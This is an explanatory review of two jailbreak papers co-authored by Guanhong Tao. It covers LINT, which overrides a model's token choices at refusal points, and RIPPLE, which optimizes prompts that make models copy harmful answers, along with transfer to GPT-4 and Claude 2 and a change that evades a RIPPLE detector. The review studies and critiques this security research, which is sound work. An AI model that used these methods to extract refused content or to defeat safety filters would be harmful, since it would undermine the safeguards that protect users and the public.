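# Jailbreaking and knowledge extraction from production language models in papers co-authored by Guanhong Tao

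## The two papers and the question they test

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and developers train the models to decline requests for dangerous, criminal or abusive material. Researchers call this safety alignment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to decline.

Safety training starts after a model has already learned from a very large body of internet text, some of it about weapons, frauds and ways of hurting people. Does the training delete that material, or only make the model less likely to produce it? No input could bring out deleted material. But if the material is only less likely to appear, anyone who finds a way to make it likely again can still get it, and fixing one jailbreak leaves it in place for the next.

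Guanhong Tao, a computer scientist who works on the security of machine-learning systems, co-authored two papers on this question while at Purdue University. In *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe LINT, which leaves the request unchanged and overrides the model's choice of words at a few points in the answer. They call this interrogation. In *Rapid Optimization for Jailbreaking LLMs via Subconscious Exploitation and Echopraxia*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe RIPPLE, which searches automatically for jailbreak prompts. The reported success rates are 92% on average for LINT's first attempts on five models and 91.5% for RIPPLE across ten.

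Both groups expected the harmful material to survive safety training. Shen and colleagues call it the model's "subconsciousness", by which they mean the probabilities the model assigns to every possible response to a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned harmful content can be forced to output it.

The groups differ over what should count as unsafe. Shen and colleagues argue that a model is still safe and aligned if it assigns some probability to a harmful answer but no input can make it output that answer. They therefore treat an unlikely harmful answer as a starting point and test whether some prompt can elicit it. That standard suits a chatbot behind a company's website but suits a downloadable model less well, because anyone who has the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can do more than type prompts.

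### Authorship and publication

Five members of Purdue's computer science department wrote the LINT paper: Zhuo Zhang, Guangyu Shen, Guanhong Tao, Siyuan Cheng and Xiangyu Zhang, in that order. They posted it as a preprint in December 2023 and published a revised version under a new title. Purdue University's *Publications* page for Tao lists that version under the 45th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, held in San Francisco in May 2024. The RIPPLE preprint followed in February 2024 with nine authors, including all five from LINT. Shen and Cheng are credited with equal contribution, and Tao is listed fourth. In computer science, the first and last authors are usually the project's leaders. Tao is neither on either paper, so the claims belong to the groups rather than to him in particular.

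The revision of LINT kept the main results but changed the explanation of the danger. In the preprint, the concern is that training data may include harmful information, such as material leaked from the dark web, which a malicious user could obtain. In the published version, *On Large Language Models’ Resilience to Coercive Interrogation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe attackers who use a model to summarize, combine and write up harmful material faster than they could by hand. They also discuss the objection that a jailbroken model adds no threat because a capable criminal can find the same content through a search engine or a dark-web forum. They set this against the view that such a model still makes criminals more productive, for instance at writing phishing emails. They call for wider debate and describe their contribution as mainly technical.

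Training might erase a passage that a model memorized, but it is much harder to erase an answer that the model assembles on the spot from individually harmless pieces, since those pieces have legitimate uses.

Tao later became an assistant professor at the University of Utah, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Guanhong Tao*. Tao's slides for a security course there, *Large Language Model Security*, cover the LINT paper and list better defences against "malicious knowledge extraction" as a direction for future research.

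He has since worked on such a defence. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies models that lose some of their safety training when a customer trains them further on a narrow task. Copying a small subset of the original model's weights back into the altered one cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% across 125 models, but reduced task performance by 2.93%. In an experiment similar to LINT, the researchers also pushed a model's internal representation of harmful questions toward the pattern it has for acceptable ones. The share of harmful questions it answered rose from 4.57% to 80.42%.

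### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, the model takes in the text so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Llama 2, the family of Meta models that both papers test, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each step produces 32,000 logits.

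The software turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A higher logit therefore means a higher probability, and no token's probability is exactly zero. One of Tao's slides shows a model continuing a sentence that begins with "Utah". "Jazz", as in the basketball team, has a probability of 0.51, "Is" has 0.21 and a hyphen has 0.12. Software that always picks the most likely token would write "Jazz". If it instead sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it would write "Is" about one time in five.

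The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. For a request *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Products of this kind shrink quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, even though every token was the most likely choice. A low total probability for a harmful answer is therefore not very informative, and it matters much more which tokens had low probabilities.

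### What safety training changes

Tao's slides describe the usual order of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word on billions to trillions of tokens from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning repeats that task on a much smaller set of dialogues, which teaches the model to follow instructions. Alignment uses even less data. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or correct the model's responses. Developers train a reward function to reproduce those judgments, then train the model further to produce responses that earn a high reward.

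The reward depends on the output text, and no step in the procedure targets stored knowledge for removal. But the procedure does change the weights, which might destroy some knowledge, so an experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

Users see only the refusal, typically a sentence such as "I cannot assist with that". Shen and colleagues observe that when a prompt contains harmful content, an aligned model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are concentrated on the words that open a standard refusal, and other openings become extremely unlikely. A refusal can also come after several sentences of compliance. Zhang and colleagues call the place where the answer turns the "intervention point".

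Suppose, as an invented example, that safety training lowers the probability of a compliant first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the later factors in the formula unchanged. The full harmful answer is now 500 times less likely, so an ordinary user will almost never see it. But someone who could force that first token would get the rest of the answer with the same probability as before. If training had deleted the knowledge instead, the model would have nothing specific to continue with after the forced token, and its text should be vague, wrong or off topic.

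Since no probability is exactly zero, every possible text is among the model's potential outputs, including gibberish. The claim that a harmful answer lies hidden there is therefore meaningful only if the tokens that lead to it rank fairly high and an experimenter has to force only a few of them. In their work on LINT, Zhang and colleagues measure both. The word "knowledge" also needs care, because fluent, detailed text can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model holds the true answer to each request, and set aside cases where it learned something false.

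The experiments also rest on the assumption that the models had serious safety training. This assumption is well supported for Llama 2, because about 350 outside and in-house specialists spent several months trying to provoke harmful output from it, a practice known as red teaming. The assumption is weaker for Vicuna, a chat model that its makers built by training an earlier Llama model on conversations that users had shared. Shen and colleagues themselves suggest that this fine-tuning may have weakened Vicuna's safeguards. Results on the Llama 2 chat models therefore carry more weight than results on Vicuna.

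### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see, which varied a good deal among the products available in 2023.

| Access | What the attacker has | Where it existed in 2023 | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | The whole model, with its logits and gradients | Open-weight models such as Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and Yi | GCG; RIPPLE's search for prompts |
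| Top-k | The *k* likeliest next tokens at each step | Some commercial interfaces | LINT |
| Text only (black-box) | Prompts in, answers out | Ordinary chat services | GPTFuzzer; RIPPLE's prompts once they transfer to another model |

The middle row is the unusual one. Zhang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models that returned the five likeliest tokens at each step: GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a September 2023 snapshot of that model, and the older text-davinci-003. They also cite Google's interface to its PaLM models as offering this kind of information. The method also required a way to continue from a chosen token. The OpenAI interface provided this because it continued any text the user supplied, including a partly written answer, so the researchers could substitute a token and carry on from there. Open-weight models don't limit the list of tokens, so an experimenter can go as far down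 the vocabulary as needed.

LINT's preprint assumes that the attacker sees the logits, while the published paper requires only the ranked tokens. This weaker requirement puts more products at risk and barely weakens the method, because LINT uses only the order of the likeliest tokens, not their exact probabilities. The published LINT paper calls its ranked lists "hard-label" information, but Shen and colleagues use "hard-label" for an attacker who sees only the finished text. They place GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 in that text-only category.

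### The earlier methods used for comparison

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson introduced in 2023, searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with an affirmative phrase. It guides the search with the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token of the prompt would affect the output. GCG therefore requires access to the model's weights, and the prompts it finds often look like nonsense to a human reader.

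GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and Xing introduced the same year, mutates human-written jailbreak prompts until one gets a harmful answer. It is named after fuzzing, the practice of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs, and it only needs to send the model text and read its replies.

Zhang and colleagues compared LINT with GCG and GPTFuzzer on the largest Llama 2 model, but they concede that this is "not a direct comparison". LINT has an advantage because it intervenes in the answer while the model is generating it, whereas GCG and GPTFuzzer can change only the prompt. The comparison between RIPPLE and GCG on open-weight models is more direct, since both search for prompts with access to the model's weights.

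## Experiments that override a model's word choices

If safety training only makes harmful answers unlikely, forcing a few unlikely tokens should be enough to elicit them. LINT, short for "LLM interrogation", directly tests that prediction.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model opens its reply compliantly with probability 0.0001 and, once it has, goes on to answer with probability 0.6. Someone who simply asks will get the answer with probability 0.0001 × 0.6 = 0.00006, or about once in 17,000 tries. Forcing a compliant opening raises the probability to 60%. Now suppose that training also makes the model break off partway through, so that only one in ten of those answers is complete. Forcing the opening then yields a full answer only 6% of the time, and the experimenter has to intervene again where the answer breaks off.

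LINT automates this. It asks the model the question unchanged. When the model refuses, LINT returns to the start of the refusal, takes tokens that the model ranked below its first choice, and has the model write a sentence from each. A separate, general-purpose language classifier scores how well each sentence works as a reply to the question. LINT keeps the highest-scoring sentence and has the model continue from there. If the model stops complying in a later sentence, LINT cuts the answer at that sentence and repeats the procedure.

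Finding where to cut an answer is hard because models often stop complying without refusing. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that had to persuade people to feed chocolate to their dogs began enthusiastically, then warned that chocolate is toxic to dogs. In another, a model answered a question about laundering money with instructions for washing clothes. The researchers first showed the models a whole answer and asked where it changed from harmful to harmless, but the models refused to discuss it. LINT instead tries each sentence boundary and has the model under test classify the text before and after it as harmful or harmless, in separate sessions. It cuts at the earliest boundary with harmful text before it and harmless text after it.

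### Results on open-weight models

The questions came from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), participants in the red-teaming track had to elicit specific undesirable behaviours from a model fine-tuned to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues put the 50 questions to seven open-weight models, five of them general-purpose, and three OpenAI interfaces. The table shows how many questions received an answer that human raters accepted, after one complete run of LINT and after up to five. In repeat runs, LINT could not reuse the sentences it had chosen earlier.

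| Model | One round | Five rounds | Average overrides per answer | Average rank of the least likely forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 44/50 | 47/50 | 3.0 | 324 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48/50 | 49/50 | 2.8 | 318 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45/50 | 49/50 | 2.7 | 281 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46/50 | 50/50 | 2.9 | 275 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47/50 | 50/50 | 2.4 | 246 |

The averages are 92% for one round and 98% for five. The Llama 2 models were hardly more resistant than Vicuna, despite their heavier safety training.

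A full answer was more than 200 tokens long, and the models typically wrote 74 to 90 tokens of harmful text between overrides, so the experimenters forced only one or two tokens in every hundred. I doubt they could have supplied the content themselves through their choice of sentences. Picking one candidate out of a thousand conveys about 10 bits of information, so three picks convey about 30, roughly enough to specify six random letters. The detail in the answers must have come from the model, though it may not be accurate.

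The ranks are relevant to whether a harmful answer is "in" the model in any meaningful sense. In Llama 2's vocabulary, a rank of 250 or 300 is in the top 1%. LINT searched only about the top 3% of the vocabulary, which caps these averages. The averages probably also overstate how far down the ranking an experimenter needs to go, because LINT takes the sentence with the best score even if an adequate one is closer to the top.

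Zhang and colleagues also tested a version on Llama 2 70B that overrode only the start of the answer. It worked for 26 of the 50 questions, compared with 47 for the full method, and its successful answers started from tokens with an average rank of about 13. Overriding the start was therefore enough for about half the questions. Most of the others also needed later overrides, which were spread fairly evenly along the answers. When the researchers chose sentences only by excluding negative wording, the first-round score fell to 14 of 50, which shows that refusals are not limited to a fixed set of phrases.

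About 20 of the 50 questions ask for persuasion, abuse or false claims, such as a professional-sounding argument that 5G phone networks cause COVID-19. A fluent model can write that without having stored any dangerous fact, so success on these questions is evidence only that an experimenter can get past a refusal. The requests for instructions are the only questions that test whether hazardous information remained in the model after training. All three questions that still failed on Yi-34B after five rounds were requests for instructions.

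Some questions also needed more overrides than others. On Llama 2 7B, one question about child labour needed one override and one about starving a child needed five. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training covers some topics better than others, which seems likely. They also suggest that the models shared similar safety data, because one question was hard for all of them. The evidence for this is weak, because that question needed three or four overrides on the Llama 2 models, not far above their averages.

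Forcing unlikely tokens might make any answer harmful. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran LINT on 50 harmless questions from a standard question-answering dataset and collected ten answers to each. None was harmful, and the researchers considered all of them reasonable. This control, which they added after the preprint, makes it unlikely that the method itself creates harmful text. Reporting how many of the answers were correct would have made the control more informative.

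### Models trained for programming

The other two open-weight models are versions of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on program code. On the instruction-following version, LINT succeeded on 28 of 50 questions in one round and 43 in five rounds. On the version specialized for Python, it succeeded on one question in one round and two in five rounds.

The researchers found that the model trained on Python tended to repeat itself instead of producing a meaningful answer, which made it seem that the training had erased the harmful material. When they added a standard penalty for repetition, the scores rose to 30 and 37 without any change to the weights. An extraction method can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned, so a low success rate alone is poor evidence that training erased anything.

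### What a shorter list of tokens protects

Zhang and colleagues imposed the interfaces' five-token limit on Llama 2 70B to compare it with the OpenAI models. They also tested each model with a short affirmative phrase at the start of its answer.

| Model, with the top five tokens visible | LINT alone | LINT with an opening phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4/50 (8%) | 33/50 (66%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 38/50 (76%) | 38/50 (76%) |
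| text-davinci-003 | 23/50 (46%) | 46/50 (92%) |

The September 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gave the same 38 of 50 in both conditions. LINT averaged 33 to 36 queries per answer on the two GPT-3.5 models and 104 on text-davinci-003, where it had to override about 14 tokens.

The Llama 2 result is the easiest to interpret because the weights are the same throughout. Success fell from 94% to 8% when the experimenters could see only five tokens, so hiding most of the list protects a well-trained model against plain LINT. Most of that protection disappeared once they could also write the first few words of the answer. To block this attack, a provider would have to restrict both the token list and the ability to write the start of the answer.

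An opening phrase doubled text-davinci-003's score to 46 of 50. The phrase contains no information about the question, so the model already had the knowledge the raters were looking for. For that reason, I don't think it scored lower than GPT-3.5 because it was less capable and knew less harmful material, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. They also conclude that commercial models pose a greater threat because of their "advanced knowledge and power", but the gap between 76% and 8% is better explained by compliant openings ranking higher in GPT-3.5 than in Llama 2, which is a difference in safety training or in the interface.

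The results on commercial models are now historical. OpenAI had already announced that text-davinci-003 would be unavailable from January 4, 2024, and its *Deprecations* page gives September 28, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Anyone can still repeat the Llama 2 experiments because the weights cannot be recalled.

### The comparison with earlier jailbreaks

The abstract of the LINT paper compares a success rate of 92% with 62% for earlier jailbreaks, but the 92% is LINT's average over five models, while the 62% is GCG's score on Llama 2 70B alone. On that model, LINT succeeded on 47 of 50 questions at the first try and GCG on 31. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 84–98% and 48–74%, so LINT's advantage there is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is slightly larger than the gap reported in the abstract.

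| Method, on Llama 2 70B | One try | Five tries | Average seconds to success | Speed relative to GPTFuzzer | Speed relative to GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 25/50 | 46/50 | 1,093 | – | – |
| GCG | 31/50 | 46/50 | 2,111 | – | – |
| LINT | 47/50 | 50/50 | 229 | 4.8× | 9.2× |
| LINT with an opening phrase | 48/50 | 50/50 | 198 | 5.5× | 10.6× |
| LINT with an opening phrase and a shorter list | 47/50 | 50/50 | 139 | 7.9× | 15.2× |

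With five tries, however, both older methods reach 46 of 50 questions and LINT reaches all 50. The four-question gap could plausibly be chance. For an attacker who can try again and recognize a good answer, LINT's advantage on this model is mostly speed.

On average, plain LINT was 4.8 times faster than GPTFuzzer and 9.2 times faster than GCG, less than the "10x to 20x" advantage that Zhang and colleagues report. Only the versions with an opening phrase beat GCG by more than a factor of ten, and no average reaches twenty. (The paper's comparison table appears to swap the labels for plain LINT and LINT with a phrase, since its other tables give 47 of 50 and 229 seconds for plain LINT.) The times cover only successful attempts, which favours the older methods because they also spent time on questions they never solved.

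One scoring rule helped GPTFuzzer and GCG, and another helped LINT. Raters did not mark down GPTFuzzer's and GCG's answers for lack of clarity, which the researchers regarded as unavoidable with those methods. But a "complete" answer could not contain any refusal. GCG's answers often broke off halfway with a refusal, whereas LINT's procedure removes them. Some of the first-try gap therefore comes from a definition of success that suits LINT. RIPPLE's experiments define success differently.

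### How far the ratings can be trusted

In the paper, two automatic classifiers marked LINT's answers to all 50 questions as harmful on every general-purpose model. This is almost entirely because LINT keeps only text that the model under test has classified as harmful, and other classifiers will nearly always agree. The 92% figure is more informative because it depends on human judgment.

The human raters were the paper's own authors, because the ethics review board considered it unacceptable to show people toxic content and would not approve outside raters. At least two authors checked whether each answer matched the meaning of any of the competition's example answers, was free of refusals, and was clear. To reduce bias, they mixed answers from 39 sources, including harmless text and known harmful answers, and replaced each source's name with a code. They redid two sets of ratings that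 failed the attention checks.

The raters disagreed 87 times, not counting the failed checks. They traced 59 of these to slips such as typing errors. Of the remaining 28, nine concerned jailbreak answers in which a rater had overlooked harmful content buried in the text, and 19 concerned LINT answers that ended ambiguously. This level of agreement is reasonable, but the codes could not fully hide which method had produced an answer. GPTFuzzer's answers were often long dialogues between invented characters, so a rater who had worked on the project could often have guessed their source. The conference's reviewers worried about the same bias and asked for the final paper to include more detail about the ratings.

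Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues reported no case in which a model had learned something false, but comparing answers with examples measures resemblance, not accuracy. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that many supposed jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning fluent text that is wrong or useless. In one case, an answer with a wrong temperature passed an older benchmark and failed only when compared with an expert's reference answer.

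Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the problem. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the results. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears, counting only the questions the model did not refuse:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

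If a model drops from 80% correct to 40%, the tax is 50%. The tax reached 92% for some methods and was close to zero for others. Most of the methods with a high tax substantially rewrote the instructions. LINT was not among the eight methods tested. It doesn't change the question, which gives some reason to expect a low tax, but it does force the model off its preferred wording, which might raise the tax. In the cases where the tax was near zero, training the model to refuse had left its ability to answer almost intact.

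The weakest experiment in the LINT paper concerns privacy. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B the names and locations of three of the authors, and LINT extracted all three email addresses. The model also produced one of the three authors' passwords when given personal details such as names and birth dates. Without LINT, it refused both requests. Three people are too few to estimate a success rate, and academics' email addresses are usually public. Zhang and colleagues concede in the published version that the model may have been guessing well instead of remembering.

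### Are jailbreaks a security threat?

In a summary printed at the end of the paper, the security conference's reviewers raised the objection about search engines against the whole line of research. They asked why an attacker would "ever default to jailbreaks over Google" if a web search takes 30 seconds and building a jailbreak takes at least several hours. They accepted the paper because the method was new and the field had not settled the matter, and they called for a consensus on whether security conferences should publish new jailbreaks.

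The objection is strongest for facts that a search engine can find, and weaker for tasks a search engine can't do, such as writing a scam script for a particular victim. The reviewers' figure of several hours also doesn't fit LINT very well, because an answer takes about four minutes on average once someone has built the software. Zhang and colleagues' reply about criminals' productivity doesn't depend on search times, and they cite reports that state-backed groups already use language models for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access).

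This reply is sensible, but it shifts the argument to tasks where the model mainly contributes fluent writing. These tasks reveal the least about whether hazardous knowledge survived safety training. For requests that do test hidden knowledge, the paper does not compare the model's answers with what a person could find online in the same time.

Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for language models in general in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices either language models or only the internet and set them biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. These results make it hard to argue that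 a model adds nothing to a web search. However, the study tested much stronger models than Llama 2, and it measured the effect of having a model, not the effect of jailbreaking one.

Even if the threat were real, not every new jailbreak would be worth publishing. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Rando argued that the field was becoming a contest for higher scores instead of improving understanding of security, and that researchers should not pursue new jailbreaks without a very good reason. LINT is easier to justify than most because it tested where in an answer refusal happens, as well as how often an attack succeeds.

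## Experiments that search for a prompt

Users of an ordinary chatbot can't override its choice of words, so they may be unable to get a harmful answer that LINT can force out. Shen and colleagues built RIPPLE to test whether a prompt alone can make a model write such an answer.

RIPPLE's full name borrows two terms from psychology as analogies. The subconscious is the part of the mind that influences behaviour without reaching awareness, and echopraxia is the involuntary imitation of another person's actions. The experiments measure probabilities and outputs, and don't depend on whether a model has anything like awareness.

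### A full answer as the target

GCG optimizes only for an affirmative opening. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they did not target a specific harmful answer because a request usually has many suitable answers, and the model may give others a higher probability than the one the attacker picked. They also wanted a single piece of text that would work with many requests, which rules out a target tied to one of them. They relied on the model to continue into harmful content once it had opened affirmatively.

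Shen and colleagues argue that this link is weak in models with serious safety training. In their example, GCG got Llama 2 7B to open affirmatively and restate the request, but the model refused in the next sentence. RIPPLE therefore targets a complete harmful answer, averaging about 200 tokens.

The model itself supplies that answer. The researchers give it the plain request and sample a batch of responses instead of taking only the most likely one, which is usually a refusal. Automatic classifiers then pick out a harmful response if the batch contains one. This step, called "subconscious exploitation", uses no overrides or unusual prompt, so it is already evidence about what safety training leaves behind. RIPPLE's high success rates imply that sampling produced a usable target for nearly every request. But Shen and colleagues don't report how many samples they needed, so it is unclear whether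 a patient user could get such answers just by repeating the request.

"Echopraxia" refers to models' tendency to repeat text from the prompt. RIPPLE starts with a prompt that contains the target and asks the model to repeat it. It then searches for changes to the prompt that lower the target's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability and equals the sum of its tokens' losses. A loss of zero means the model is certain to write the target, and each additional unit makes the target about 2.7 times less likely.

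The search tests whether the model will write the harmful answer in response to a prompt. An attacker who reaches this stage already has that answer, so the search can't give them new information.

### Resistance at the first and last tokens

Asking the models to repeat the target answers gave those answers a low average loss, but it succeeded in only 15.85% of cases, averaged over six models. Shen and colleagues examined the loss token by token and found that resistance was concentrated at the start and end of the answer. Refusals begin at the first token, and at the end the models tended to add a warning instead of stopping.

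One plot in Shen and colleagues' later version, apparently of a single answer about 80 tokens long, shows the size of the effect. The loss is 21.0 at the first token (a probability of about one in 1.3 billion), 11.2 at the last (about one in 73,000), and at most 4.0 at the nine labelled positions in between (at least about one in 55). This pattern barely shows in the average loss, because a single token with a loss of 21 adds only about 0.1 to an average over 200 tokens.

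A token with a probability of one in a billion would almost never be sampled. If this target came from the model's own samples, either its opening was far more likely in reply to the plain request than to an instruction to repeat harmful text, or the researchers sampled in a way that favours unlikely tokens. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

The result at the first token agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that most of LINT's overrides fell there. In the middle of the answer, LINT often had to intervene again, whereas RIPPLE's losses were low. This is probably because RIPPLE's prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to keep copying once it has started. The low losses are therefore poor evidence that a model would continue unaided.

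Shen and colleagues also removed parts of RIPPLE one at a time and tested each version on 50 requests with Llama 2 7B. Without the repetition start, the success rate fell from 98% to 80%. Removing any other part, including an adjustment aimed at the two ends, led to only one fewer success in 50 and mainly made the search slower.

### Results on open-weight models

The main test used 520 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues built for GCG. The table shows success rates and average search times on six open-weight models. The middle column gives results for a variant of GCG that used RIPPLE's full answers as its target instead of an affirmative phrase.

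| Model | GCG | GCG with full answers as targets | RIPPLE | GCG, seconds | RIPPLE, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.15% | 8.00% | 98.85% | 953 | 686 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.50% | 4.00% | 96.92% | 2,697 | 1,155 |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.46% | 74.00% | 96.92% | 426 | 497 |
| Falcon-7B | 75.58% | 58.00% | 99.23% | 1,271 | 266 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 73.08% | 76.00% | 99.04% | 689 | 526 |
| Alpaca-7B | 84.62% | 80.00% | 97.50% | 524 | 194 |
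| Average | 55.90% | 50.00% | 98.08% | 1,093 | 554 |

The table here swaps the paper's two GCG entries for Vicuna, and its two for Baichuan2. The paper's printed columns average 57.31% and 48.59%, but its text gives averages of 55.90% and 50.00%, which match the columns only after the swap. The fractions also support the swap, because 74% and 76% equal 37 and 38 requests out of 50 but don't correspond to a whole number out of 520. Every figure in the middle column is a whole number out of 50, so the researchers probably ran that variant on only 50 requests.

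The swap also explains the abstract's claim of an "8x reduction in overhead". RIPPLE was about eight times faster than the GCG variant but only twice as fast as ordinary GCG, and on Vicuna it was slightly slower.

The Llama 2 rows are the most informative. GCG mostly failed there and RIPPLE almost always succeeded, so the low GCG scores did not mean that these models were safe from prompts. Using a full answer as the target made GCG worse on both models, so that change was not enough by itself. As with Vicuna, successes on Falcon and Alpaca are weaker evidence about safety training, because Shen and colleagues list only the Llama 2 models and Baichuan2, of the six, as having documented safety training.

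RIPPLE's margin over GCG is less certain than its own success rate. Shen and colleagues measured 21.15% for GCG on Llama 2 7B, but Zou and colleagues had reported 56% on that model when they searched separately for each request, and 84% when they tested one shared piece of text on 100 new requests. Zhang and colleagues got 31 of 50 with GCG on the 70B model. Shen and colleagues changed some of GCG's settings to match RIPPLE's, which may have weakened GCG. Still, the highest of these GCG scores is well below RIPPLE's 98.85%.

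The studies also count successes differently. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses Zou and colleagues' test, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of stock phrases. This test can count nonsense as a success, and it rejects a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal".

RIPPLE's scoring is better because a separate judge, based on GPT-4, scored only the final answers. Three other automatic judges guided the choice of targets and the search, and a search can produce answers that exploit the errors of the judges guiding it. But the researchers counted any score above 2 out of 5 as a success, and an answer can get a 3 if it is related to the request without being "glaringly inappropriate". They report no human check of the scores, and the judge did not assess whether the instructions in an answer would work.

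Shen and colleagues also report that RIPPLE's prompts are more varied than GCG's, with diversity scores of 55% and 23%. They argue that an attack whose prompts all look alike exposes only a small part of a model's weaknesses. That is reasonable, but each RIPPLE prompt is built around the answer to a different request, so the prompts would differ even if they all exploited the same weakness.

### Transfer to commercial models

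The weights of commercial chatbots are private, so Shen and colleagues used prompts found on Llama 2 13B. They presented the altered text to four commercial models as a damaged passage and asked the models to restore it. They used 50 AdvBench requests and sent each prompt once.

| Model (early 2024, since retired) | RIPPLE | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46/50 (92%) | 32/50 (64%) |
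| GPT-4 | 43/50 (86%) | 30/50 (60%) |
| Bard | 39/50 (78%) | 32/50 (64%) |
| Claude 2 | 37/50 (74%) | 20/50 (40%) |

DeepInception, an earlier method, hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. With 50 requests per model, the 95% confidence intervals for RIPPLE's success rate range from about 81–97% on GPT-3.5-turbo to 60–84% on Claude 2, so the order of models with similar rates could be due to chance. GPT-4 was both a target and the final judge, so it graded its own answers. The ten results on open-weight and commercial models average 91.8%, slightly above the 91.5% in the abstract.

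Llama 2 13B produced the harmful content in this test, and the commercial models received it in garbled form and rewrote it clearly. Each success therefore shows that a model failed to refuse, but not that it knew the answer, because a model with good English and no hazardous knowledge could do much of the restoration. The commercial models may have added details where the text was badly damaged. Shen and colleagues did not measure how much, though they could have estimated it by comparing each output with the original Llama 2 answer.

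This also makes the comparison with DeepInception uneven, because RIPPLE gives the model the content along with the request, while DeepInception leaves the model to produce the content.

GCG's transfer results are better evidence of what the commercial models themselves know, because its prompts contain no harmful answer. Zou and colleagues tried several prompts on each of 388 requests and counted a request as a success if any prompt worked. Their success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. RIPPLE's much higher rate of 74% on Claude 2 suggests that the model was much better at refusing to produce harmful content than at recognizing it in damaged text. However, the two studies used different scoring and may have tested different versions of the model.

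The work appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 with its original abstract. Shen and colleagues added no newer models, so the transfer results show only how four chatbots behaved in early 2024.

### Detection

A provider could try to detect such prompts before they do harm. Shen and colleagues tested an existing detector on 50 prompts, and it caught 6% of them on GPT-3.5-turbo and 2% on GPT-4.

Shen and colleagues then designed a check specifically for RIPPLE and tried it on Llama 2 7B. It caught 96% of the attack prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. After they changed the attack to avoid the check, it caught only 10% of the attack prompts, the same rate at which it flagged harmless ones, so it could no longer tell the two apart. The change roughly doubled the search time, from 654 to 1,387 seconds. It may also have made the attack less effective, but they give no success rate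 for the changed prompts.

Neither test covers a filter that judges whether the finished answer is harmful. RIPPLE looks vulnerable to one because the answers it elicits are readable, even though its prompts are garbled. GPT-4 scored the answer as harmful in every success the paper reports, so a provider that ran the same judge on each answer before showing it to the user could have blocked nearly all of them. The provider would have had to pay for the extra computation and accept some false alarms, whose rate Shen and colleagues did not measure. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave such a filter out.

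### What counts as a jailbreak?

The LINT and RIPPLE papers share authors but set different standards for what their experiments must show. In the RIPPLE paper, Shen and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if an input makes the model output harmful content. They name LINT among the studies that also count finding such content in the model's probabilities. In the published LINT paper, Zhang and colleagues treat the hidden content itself as the exposure, so they call open-weight models and models that reveal their most likely tokens extremely dangerous.

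The right standard depends on the attacker's access. LINT's suits attackers who have the weights, because a model that no prompt could jailbreak would still be vulnerable to them. RIPPLE's suits attackers who can only type into a chat window. An interface that shows a few likely tokens falls between the two, as in LINT's results with five visible tokens.

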